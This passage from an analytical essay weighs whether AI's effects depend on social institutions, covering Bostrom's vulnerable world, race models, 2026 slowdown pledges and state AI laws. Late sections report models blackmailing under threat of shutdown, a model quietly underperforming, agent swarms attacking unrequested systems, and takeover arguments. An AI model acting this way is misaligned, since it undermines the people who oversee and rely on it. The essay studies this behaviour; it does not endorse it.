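The most useful figures would be the percentages of neglected and maintained systems that attackers take over each year. Suppose that before AI they took over 4 percent of neglected systems and 1 percent of maintained ones. If the figures for 2027 were 8 percent and 0.5 percent, AI would look like an amplifier of existing weakness. If they were 2 percent and 0.5 percent, the verdict on neglected systems would be wrong. Researchers would also have to record how much damage each takeover did and look for other causes of the change, such as police arresting more or fewer criminals.

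Such a fall is possible, because AI could also do the neglected maintenance. Engineers already use it to rewrite old programs, and a hosting company could use it to move abandoned websites to supported versions of PHP. The first evidence of this would be a rapid drop in the number of servers running version 8.1 or older, which Censys tracks. If that number is still about the same at the end of 2027, AI will have sped up the discovery of flaws without doing much to fix them.

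The verdict on maintained software would reverse if attackers regularly used AI to find flaws and break in through them before a fix existed, because careful maintenance is no protection against that. CrowdSec lists earlier signs of trouble for PHP, including a public attack that works on an ordinary installation and a rise above the roughly 130 new attacking addresses a day it saw in late October. Well-staffed organisations would also have far less reason for confidence if the AI Security Institute repeated its test with the safeguards on and a human team defending the network with the same AI, and the attackers still won nearly every time.

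## Judging whether coordination and governance can change the outcome

A small charity can make its website much safer by paying a good host to maintain it, but it can't buy protection from a war between great powers or an epidemic that began in someone else's laboratory. For such dangers, the strength of one organisation, or even one country, matters less than whether and how quickly states and companies can restrain one another.

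### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. So far the balls have been white, for inventions that do good, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

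That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly every crime, even one that over 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

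Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify dangers that would justify drastic remedies, and a disaster of this size plausibly would.

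Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't specify when a catastrophe would happen, so a long period without one could not refute it. It is more useful for working out which institutions a given danger would require, and Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability for this purpose.

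| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Capacity it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction and can now cause it | Extremely reliable policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": the superpower that attacks first survives almost unharmed | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Global governance |
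| 2b | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter | Nobody foresees the harm | More careful study before anyone goes ahead |

A country can be strong in one of these capacities and weak in another. Excellent police do nothing to prevent a first strike, and Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. A claim that good institutions will make AI turn out well therefore needs to specify which institutions and which danger.

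In the easy nukes case, preventing disaster can also require far more policing capacity than exists anywhere. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 would still get through, and each could destroy a city. The police would have to stop about 99.99 percent to bring the expected number who get through below one.

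### Surveillance and the narrow corridor

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is a form of policing that might achieve this. Everybody wears around their neck a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 percent of world output.

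Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build the surveillance system, and he names its main dangers. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, there might be no other country left to show a better way. He argues for considering such measures early because a dangerous discovery might become public only hours or days before somebody used it, while the system would take years to build. A state could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a later government could switch it on. As a protection, Bostrom suggests requiring the consent of several independent bodies before anyone can see a recording. He thinks this may be technically possible, but leaves open how likely it is in practice.

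Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, two of the economists who studied Atlantic trade, give a reason to doubt that such protections would last. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives only where state and society are about equally strong. If the state is too weak, people live in fear of one another or under rigid custom, and if society is too weak, the state becomes despotic. A country stays in the corridor between these conditions only if both state and society keep growing stronger. On this view, more governance capacity is good only when citizens' power to check it grows too. The Chinese authorities that bought facial recognition after protests were effective against protesters because they noticed a problem, decided what to do and enforced the decision.

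Samuel Hammond, an American policy economist, applied the corridor to AI in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). If citizens and companies adopt AI much faster than the government does, they can evade or overwhelm it, and the country falls into disorder. Despotism follows if the state uses AI to watch everybody. A government that avoids AI altogether to protect liberty may therefore lose that liberty to disorder.

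Manheim's fragile world hypothesis concerns accumulated complexity rather than a single fatal invention, and he says some of his conclusions are the opposite of Bostrom's. The two concerns can conflict. A single global authority would help prevent a first strike, but every country would then depend on it, so its failure or capture would harm them all at once. Spreading power among many governments would reduce this shared dependence but make agreement harder.

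For AI, the case for watching everybody is weak at present because only a few companies can build the strongest models, and governments can watch those companies instead. The case would be stronger if anyone could download a model capable of guiding an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Bostrom advises starting with narrow measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own DNA synthesis machines.

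### A race between two developers

Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real-world example of powerful actors having reasons to take a devastating risk. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap people who all want to avoid a disaster. Developers A and B each choose between care and speed. Each values winning without a disaster at 100 and every other outcome at 0.

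- If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 5 percent. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5.
- If only one is fast, it wins 90 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The fast developer can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, and the careful one 8.
- If both are fast, the odds are even again, but the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Each can expect 30.

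| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 8, B 72 |
| **A is fast** | A 72, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (72 rather than 47.5) or fast (30 rather than 8). The same is true for B, so both choose speed and get 30, although each would have got 47.5 if both had been careful. The chance of disaster is also eight times as high as it would have been if both had been careful.

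A penalty of 25 for speed reverses this. The fast developer now gets 47 against a careful rival and 5 against a fast one, so care is slightly better in both cases. Neither developer incurs the penalty, and both are better off because it exists. But this works only if they believe it will be enforced. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the penalty has to be about 50 to have the same effect.

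*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the real situation has this structure, known as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing carries large risks for the racer too, that people overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The numbers above can illustrate the point about risk if each developer counts a disaster as a loss of 200 instead of zero. Two careful developers then get 37.5 each, while a fast one facing a careful rival gets 32. Against a fast rival, a careful developer gets −32 and a fast one gets −50, so care is the better choice in both cases, even without a penalty.

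This objection is good if the people in charge believe the danger is real and would suffer from it themselves. It is weaker for a leader who doubts the danger, or who thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. Evidence about the risks could therefore partly deter developers as a fine would, by changing what they think they have to lose.

### What makes racing more or less dangerous

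*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. The race depends mostly on capability when µ is large and mostly on how much safety teams give up when µ is small. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 1, a team minds it as much as a disaster, as A and B did in the original example, and at e = 0, it doesn't care who wins.

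Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team with safety level s that cuts it by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this number is above 1. The table applies the model's formulas to µ = 1.

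| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams that know neither their own skill nor each other's removes the danger. Mergers, shared discoveries and trust between rivals could therefore help even without a regulator. Adding teams increases the danger in every column here. But when skill matters much more than it does in these cases and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

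The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's progress, because teams that know they are almost level have the strongest reason to skimp on safety. If that held in reality, laws that force AI companies to disclose their progress could do harm.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by changing course alone. If the risk is low, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint from an even start is not. If the risk is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels of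 risk, both are stable, so coordination can decide the outcome. Two pairs of firms with the same technology and profits could end up with very different risks because one pair expected restraint and the other expected a race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide what it has built until release can gain a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating benefits it more. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot respond to cheating. AI companies release models repeatedly and can revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond is closer to reality, and disclosure probably does more good than harm.

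In their model, self-interest may also provide little restraint. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety research. With a constant hazard rate, keeping pace makes both firms better off only if racing carries a hazard above 10 percent a year. At 9 percent, two firms that cared only about profit would both prefer to race, because they count their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else. A public that shared the danger but not the profits would want them to slow down at a far lower level of risk.

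People may not reason like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players with a 90 percent cap chose the unsafe option about as often as those with a 60 percent cap, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

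The results about opponents and falling behind come from an exploratory analysis done after the two planned hypotheses had failed. The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Still, the experiment suggests that raising a penalty may achieve less than the example of A and B implies, and that letting each developer see that its rival is being careful may achieve more.

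### The slowdown that AI companies asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

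Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out the most detailed plan. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to build its successors, so progress had accelerated since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

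- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to using outside evaluators, since the other steps need partners. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement between governments is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on joint testing of models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself.

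The plan for an agreement between companies soon faced a challenge under competition law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people the alleged agreement may have harmed.

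AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

The example of A and B doesn't show whether the companies are sincere, because both developers gain from an enforced rule and would ask for one whether they feared a disaster or only wanted easier competition. The details of a proposal are better evidence of sincerity. A rule that lets outsiders inspect the biggest companies burdens them, while a private agreement on release dates could mostly protect their profits. A public body that set the limits and published its reasons would avoid much of the conflict with competition law.

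So far, the fastest companies have not visibly slowed down. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR's data ran from mid-August to late October, starting a month before Amodei's essay, so they cannot show what effect it had. But they fit the prediction that a company will keep racing while its rivals do, even when its leader wants everybody to slow down. METR could make the estimate only because Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff. Outsiders can therefore see the race more clearly than before but still have no power to slow it.

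### Timing a government's response

Noticing a problem, deciding what to do and enforcing the decision each take time. An assessor can add these times together and compare the total with the warning time, which runs from the first detectable sign of a danger to serious harm. Governance arrives in time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce < warning time

Protecting the ozone layer was a success by this measure. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. This 22-year response was fast enough because the damage built up slowly. Bostrom contrasts such hopes for coordination with the record on nuclear weapons. Both superpowers recognised the danger throughout the Cold War, but decades of effort produced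 only limited disarmament.

When technology develops faster, governments get less warning of its dangers. A government that needs three years to respond can handle a danger that gives four years' warning. If AI doubles the pace of development, the warning may shrink to two years, and the same government would respond too late even though it works as well as before. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) treats such differences in speed as a central risk of AI and argues that governments should anticipate problems instead of waiting for deployment. Its framework is conceptual and includes no measurements, so an assessor still has to find out how much warning a danger gives and how long the government needs to respond.

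Past cases are the best source for judging how well institutions notice problems, decide what to do and enforce their decisions. For noticing, the assessor can count the days between the first sign of trouble inside a company and when an official with the power to act hears of it. For deciding, they can measure how long earlier warnings took to produce a binding rule. PHP's maintainers, for instance, spent about two years on a flaw they already knew about. For enforcement, they need the share of violators who changed what they were doing. Udaipur's health administration would have scored badly on this measure, even though it would have scored well on the penalties it announced.

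A weak stage also limits how much a regulator gains from improving the others. Suppose a regulator notices 80 percent of dangerous projects, reaches a decision in time on half of those, and enforces half of its decisions. It stops 20 percent of all dangerous projects. Noticing every project would raise this to 25 percent, while enforcing every decision would raise it to 40 percent.

### Three American state laws

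California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to large developers of advanced AI. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Stage | Main provisions | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Companies report serious safety incidents, and California protects whistleblowers | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
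| Decide | Companies publish their own safety frameworks | Each company decides for itself |
| Enforce | New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Illinois requires yearly independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |

The laws are most effective at getting dangers noticed. A 72-hour reporting deadline is short enough for most dangers, and a published framework lets journalists and courts check a company's conduct against it. However, the deadline helps only after a company has recognised an incident and chosen to report it. A dangerous model that has not yet caused an incident could go unnoticed inside the company for months. Evaluators with employee-like access would help to detect such dangers sooner.

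The laws leave most decisions to the companies. Amodei classes all three as transparency laws and argues that the risks now call for binding rules, with technical testing modelled on what the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Amodei's later proposals under headings that include required risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. A speed limit would be very different from a transparency law, because it would restrain even a company that had reported everything honestly.

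The fines are also too small to change the incentives of a race. New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, even for the smallest of them. In the example of A and B, the penalty had to equal a quarter of the value of winning. Public embarrassment or lost customers may deter a company more than the fine, but nobody has measured that effect.

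Illinois's audits would be the first under any state law, but they may start too late to protect against the dangers that worry Amodei most. In September 2026 he feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That would be by September 2027, at least three months before the first audit could begin. His forecast could easily be wrong, and his company benefits when people think its technology is powerful. But the audits will also start about a year and a half after the governor's signature in July 2026. If Anthropic merely keeps up the pace that METR estimated, it will make as much progress in that time as it would have made in three years at its earlier pace.

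The three laws together do fairly well on the noticing part of the timing test and poorly on deciding and enforcing. Confidence in this judgment is only medium, because two of the laws have not taken effect and early cases could show that publicity works better than fines. Even perfect state laws would leave the coordination problem between countries unsolved, because Illinois can audit an American company but cannot make a Chinese one slow down.

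### AI's own effect on governance capacity

AI can also make governments slower. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes governing as a loop in which institutions take in demands and information, process them and explain their decisions to the public. AI can disrupt each part. It lets people produce plausible documents with far less effort than officials need to check them, and it can make decisions that nobody can audit. In January 2024, days before the New Hampshire primary, robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged an estimated 25,000 voters not to vote in it.

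Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about an issue and knows something about it. If AI writes everybody's letters, officials lose that sign, even when every sender is a real citizen with an honest complaint. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that such problems are already visible to varying degrees. However, they analyse how institutions could fail and do not measure how much capacity any government has lost. They also acknowledge that easier thinking and coordination might make new kinds of institutions possible.

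In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) is more hopeful about AI tools that remain under human control, and expects them to help people govern more powerful systems. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, he suggests that governments could enforce limits by requiring those companies to build in ways of measuring and restricting how much computing an AI developer uses. This would become less effective if developers learned to build dangerous models with ordinary hardware.

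An agency that receives three times as many submissions as its staff can read could keep up by using its own AI, but its officials would then rely on summaries of documents they haven't read. To check whether this has restored its capacity, the agency could have experienced staff read a random sample of the submissions in full and count how often they would have decided differently. It would also need tools about as good as those of the companies it supervises, which can use their strongest models internally before outsiders have access.

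## When social context does not decide the outcome

Inspections, fines and better-equipped officials can shape the effects of AI only while people direct the systems and governments depend on people. Many researchers expect both conditions to continue. Others argue that AI will push societies toward the same result, whatever their institutions.

In the interaction test, the common effect, b, would then be large compared with dS, the part that depends on a society's prior state. If b were larger than dS even for AI that people fully controlled, the amplification thesis would be false. If b were larger only for AI that had escaped control, the thesis would still hold, but with a narrower scope.

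### The case that context decides

The best-known argument that society will stay in control of AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that institutions will shape what it does. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply small effects. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will be an agent in deciding its own future.

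Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about speed. Inventing a better model, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt the product are separate steps, and each has its own speed limit. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

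AI had improved enormously by November 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. In one of their examples, a drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take 8 years, and halving the testing time would save just as much without any AI. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who end the analysis there, because regulators could change the testing process. In their view, a society's institutions determine what it gets from AI, but the society can reform those institutions in response.

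*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since the effects could be gradual only at first. This is a good objection, because slow adoption gives a society more time but does not determine where it ends up. Where human work is the bottleneck, it may also stop being one if AI learns to do that work.

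*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model condenses what millions of people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Print and markets transformed societies, but people also built institutions such as libel law and deposit insurance to limit the damage. Farrell and colleagues stress that building these institutions took long and deliberate effort.

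They also say that AI systems resembling intelligent agents would raise a separate question, and in March 2025 they considered such systems very far off. Twenty-one months later, agents built on large models could take over a hardened computer network without human help, which a library catalogue, one of their comparisons, can't do. Their account still explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but no longer explains everything the models do.

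### Machines that favour a social order

Some technologies may favour a particular distribution of power no matter who uses them. In the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986; first published 1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes two ways this can happen. A machine's design can settle a dispute in one side's favour, or a technology can require a certain kind of authority to work.

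In the mid-1880s, the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his Chicago factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could operate them, which let him get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. This fits the amplification thesis, because the machines did what their owner intended. Winner's most famous example is his claim that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep buses, and therefore poor and black New Yorkers, away from a public beach. It would fit the thesis too, but historians dispute it.

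The effects of the mechanical tomato harvester are harder to attribute to anyone's intentions. Researchers at the University of California developed it to pick a whole row in one pass. It saved $5 to $7 a ton over hand picking, but each machine cost more than $50,000. A farm that grew 500 tons a year and saved $7 on each ton would have needed over 14 years to recover the price. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the controversy found that the developers had never wanted to concentrate the industry.

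Even here, context had some influence. Winner blames decades of public research that favoured big agricultural companies. Small growers could perhaps have shared a machine if they had been organised to do so. Winner considers the technology flexible, meaning that people could have built or used something similar with different results.

Winner's example of an inflexible technology is the atom bomb, which is so destructive that any owner, democratic or not, has to keep it under a strict chain of command. However, he distinguishes the conditions inside a technical system from those in the society around it. The United States, Britain and France have had nuclear weapons for decades and have remained democracies. He worried more about plutonium as a fuel for power stations, because the fear of theft could lead governments to spy on workers and ordinary citizens.

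Winner also describes a weaker relationship, in which a technology is "strongly compatible" with a social order but doesn't require it. Advocates of solar power said it was compatible with democracy in this way, since a town can run its own panels more easily than its own nuclear reactor.

Advanced AI seems strongly compatible with central control, because training the best models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it. But those companies can share the finished models. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) contrasts closed models with those that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have let anyone download, and argues that whether companies release their models already affects who governs AI and who adopts it.

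Winner's argument refutes the idea that every technology is neutral until somebody uses it, and it applies to AI that people fully control. Refuting the amplification thesis would also require showing that AI concentrates power to a similar degree in, say, Norway and China, which nobody has done. A more cautious conclusion is that b is not zero. Winner also thinks people have the most choice when a technology is new, before equipment, investment and habit make early decisions hard to reverse. If so, a society's institutions matter most in a technology's first years, and a study that begins later may underestimate their effect.

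### Competition between societies

A society can reject a technology and then lose to a rival that adopted it. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe called a version of this idea military–economic adaptationism. He argued that those who think society shapes technology and those who think technology shapes society can both be right, at different scales. Within one company or town, people argue about a machine, redesign it and sometimes refuse it. Across many countries and over long periods, economic and military competition limits which of these choices can last.

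This kind of selection doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose countries with a tenth of the world economy adopt a technology and grow by 5 percent a year, while the rest refuse it and grow by 2 percent. After 100 years, the adopters have two-thirds of the world economy, even if no other country has joined them. If the technology lets adopters grow by 20 percent a year, they reach two-thirds in 18 years. An AI that greatly accelerated growth would therefore accelerate the selection. In reality, many other countries would copy the adopters long before then, and some adopters might conquer their neighbours.

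East Asia in the nineteenth century provides evidence for both sides. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin ask why Japan modernised its state after 1868 while Qing China failed to. Neorealist theorists of international relations expect threatened states to strengthen themselves, but Haym and Motin point out that states are not equally able to modernise. Foreign pressure alone did not produce a modern state. Yet the Qing dynasty fell in 1912, as we would expect from Dafoe's theory, although rebellions and other domestic problems had also weakened it. Competition therefore helped determine which kind of state survived, even though context seems to have determined which of the two adapted.

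Competition may also leave societies with more choices than it seems to. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies. It concludes that there were more workable paths than we would assume, although such cases may be less relevant today.

Even when competition makes a technology hard to avoid, politics can decide its details, as it did with railways. Jedlička recounts that a British law of 1846 settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty widths before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. A country that wanted to compete probably needed railways, but not that particular width. Such details could matter far more with AI. Two countries might both need their police to use AI to keep up with criminals, but only one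 might require a judge's permission to search the recordings.

The pressure to adopt also varies. A country with no serious rival can wait, and countries can all hold back if they enforce an agreement, just as two racing developers can.

Dafoe's argument limits the amplification thesis even if AI stays under human control, because people make every decision to adopt. Societies differ greatly over a few years, and their prior state can explain much of what happens to them, but over a century competition may eliminate or transform the societies that differ most. The coefficient d could stay the same while S varied less, so that differences between societies explained less of what happened to them. A supporter of the thesis might answer that competition is itself a trend that AI amplifies. That may be true, but it would make the thesis untestable again.

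### An AI with aims of its own

Toyama set aside the possibility that an AI might pursue goals nobody had given it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it the subject of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue as follows:

- Developers don't write a modern AI's goals into it. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want.
- Many different goals could produce good behaviour in training, so an AI may end up with aims that its developers never intended.
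- Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off. An AI far more capable than people could therefore take control, and everyone would die as a side effect.

None of these steps depends on who builds the AI. An honest democracy would get the same result as a dictatorship, so d would be zero and b would be catastrophic.

Current models provide some evidence for the early steps. Researchers at Anthropic put leading models in simulated situations where their goals conflicted or somebody threatened to shut them down. Many of the models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, sometimes after acknowledging that it was unethical. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. These findings show that a model can act against its users' wishes, but not that any model has lasting aims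 of its own or could take over the world.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, offer an explanation that seems to reconcile such behaviour with the amplification thesis. They argue that the models learned it from human writing, which is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Blackmail is an extreme case of the same kind of bargaining. Training a model to be polite makes these strategies less likely but does not remove them, so they can return under pressure. They therefore see the main danger of advanced AI as the amplification of human intelligence, power and contradictions, rather than hostile intent.

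But this kind of amplification differs from the kind in the thesis. If a model learned blackmail from the writing of all humanity, it would bring the same tendency to every country that used it, however honest the local officials were. The source of a strategy also doesn't determine whose aims it serves. A child who learns to lie from their parents may later lie to them. So even if Sornette and colleagues are right about where bad behaviour comes from, that behaviour need not amplify the user's intentions.

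Another reply is that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an online essay comparing the two views, identifies this as the central disagreement. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, so they concentrate on controlling the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model gets power only if people and institutions give it access to money, machines and decisions. This reply is strong for a system that can only answer questions, but weaker for agents that can break into networks, because they may be able to take access that nobody gave them.

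Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a much weaker argument when it dismisses the scenario as a familiar theme of science fiction. Novelists also wrote about submarines and Moon landings, so we can't judge whether a story will happen from how familiar it is.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, context matters before anyone builds such an AI. They want an international ban, which would be pointless if societies had no influence on the outcome. But a society's own institutions might do little to protect it. Suppose ten countries build very powerful AI. Nine are careful, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The tenth is careless and has a 40 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the overall chance of disaster is about 45 percent. If the nine careful countries eliminated their own risk, it would still be 40 percent. If they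 persuaded the tenth to be equally careful, it would fall to about 10 percent.

This objection therefore limits the thesis to AI that stays under human direction. It doesn't weaken the thesis for such AI, because an AI that does what people want can still amplify their intentions. Human direction can also be partial. An AI that does some tasks badly without its users noticing still mostly serves them, and an organisation that checks the work carefully will lose less than one that doesn't. But if an AI became powerful enough to ignore the people checking it, that difference between organisations would disappear.

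### Governments that no longer need their people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its own civilisation even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think we easily overlook the second reason because we have never seen what happens when these systems don't need people.

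In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, much of that money stops going to workers. A company whose managers insist on keeping people in charge may lose to one that leaves more decisions to AI.

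Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need workers to pay taxes, officials to apply the law and soldiers to keep order, and those soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools and this raises people's later earnings by $4 billion. With a 30 percent income tax, it gets back $1.2 billion, so even a ruler who cared only about revenue would build the schools. If AI did most of the work, the same schools might raise earnings by only $1 billion and bring in $300 million. The ruler would then build them only out of kindness or because citizens could insist on it.

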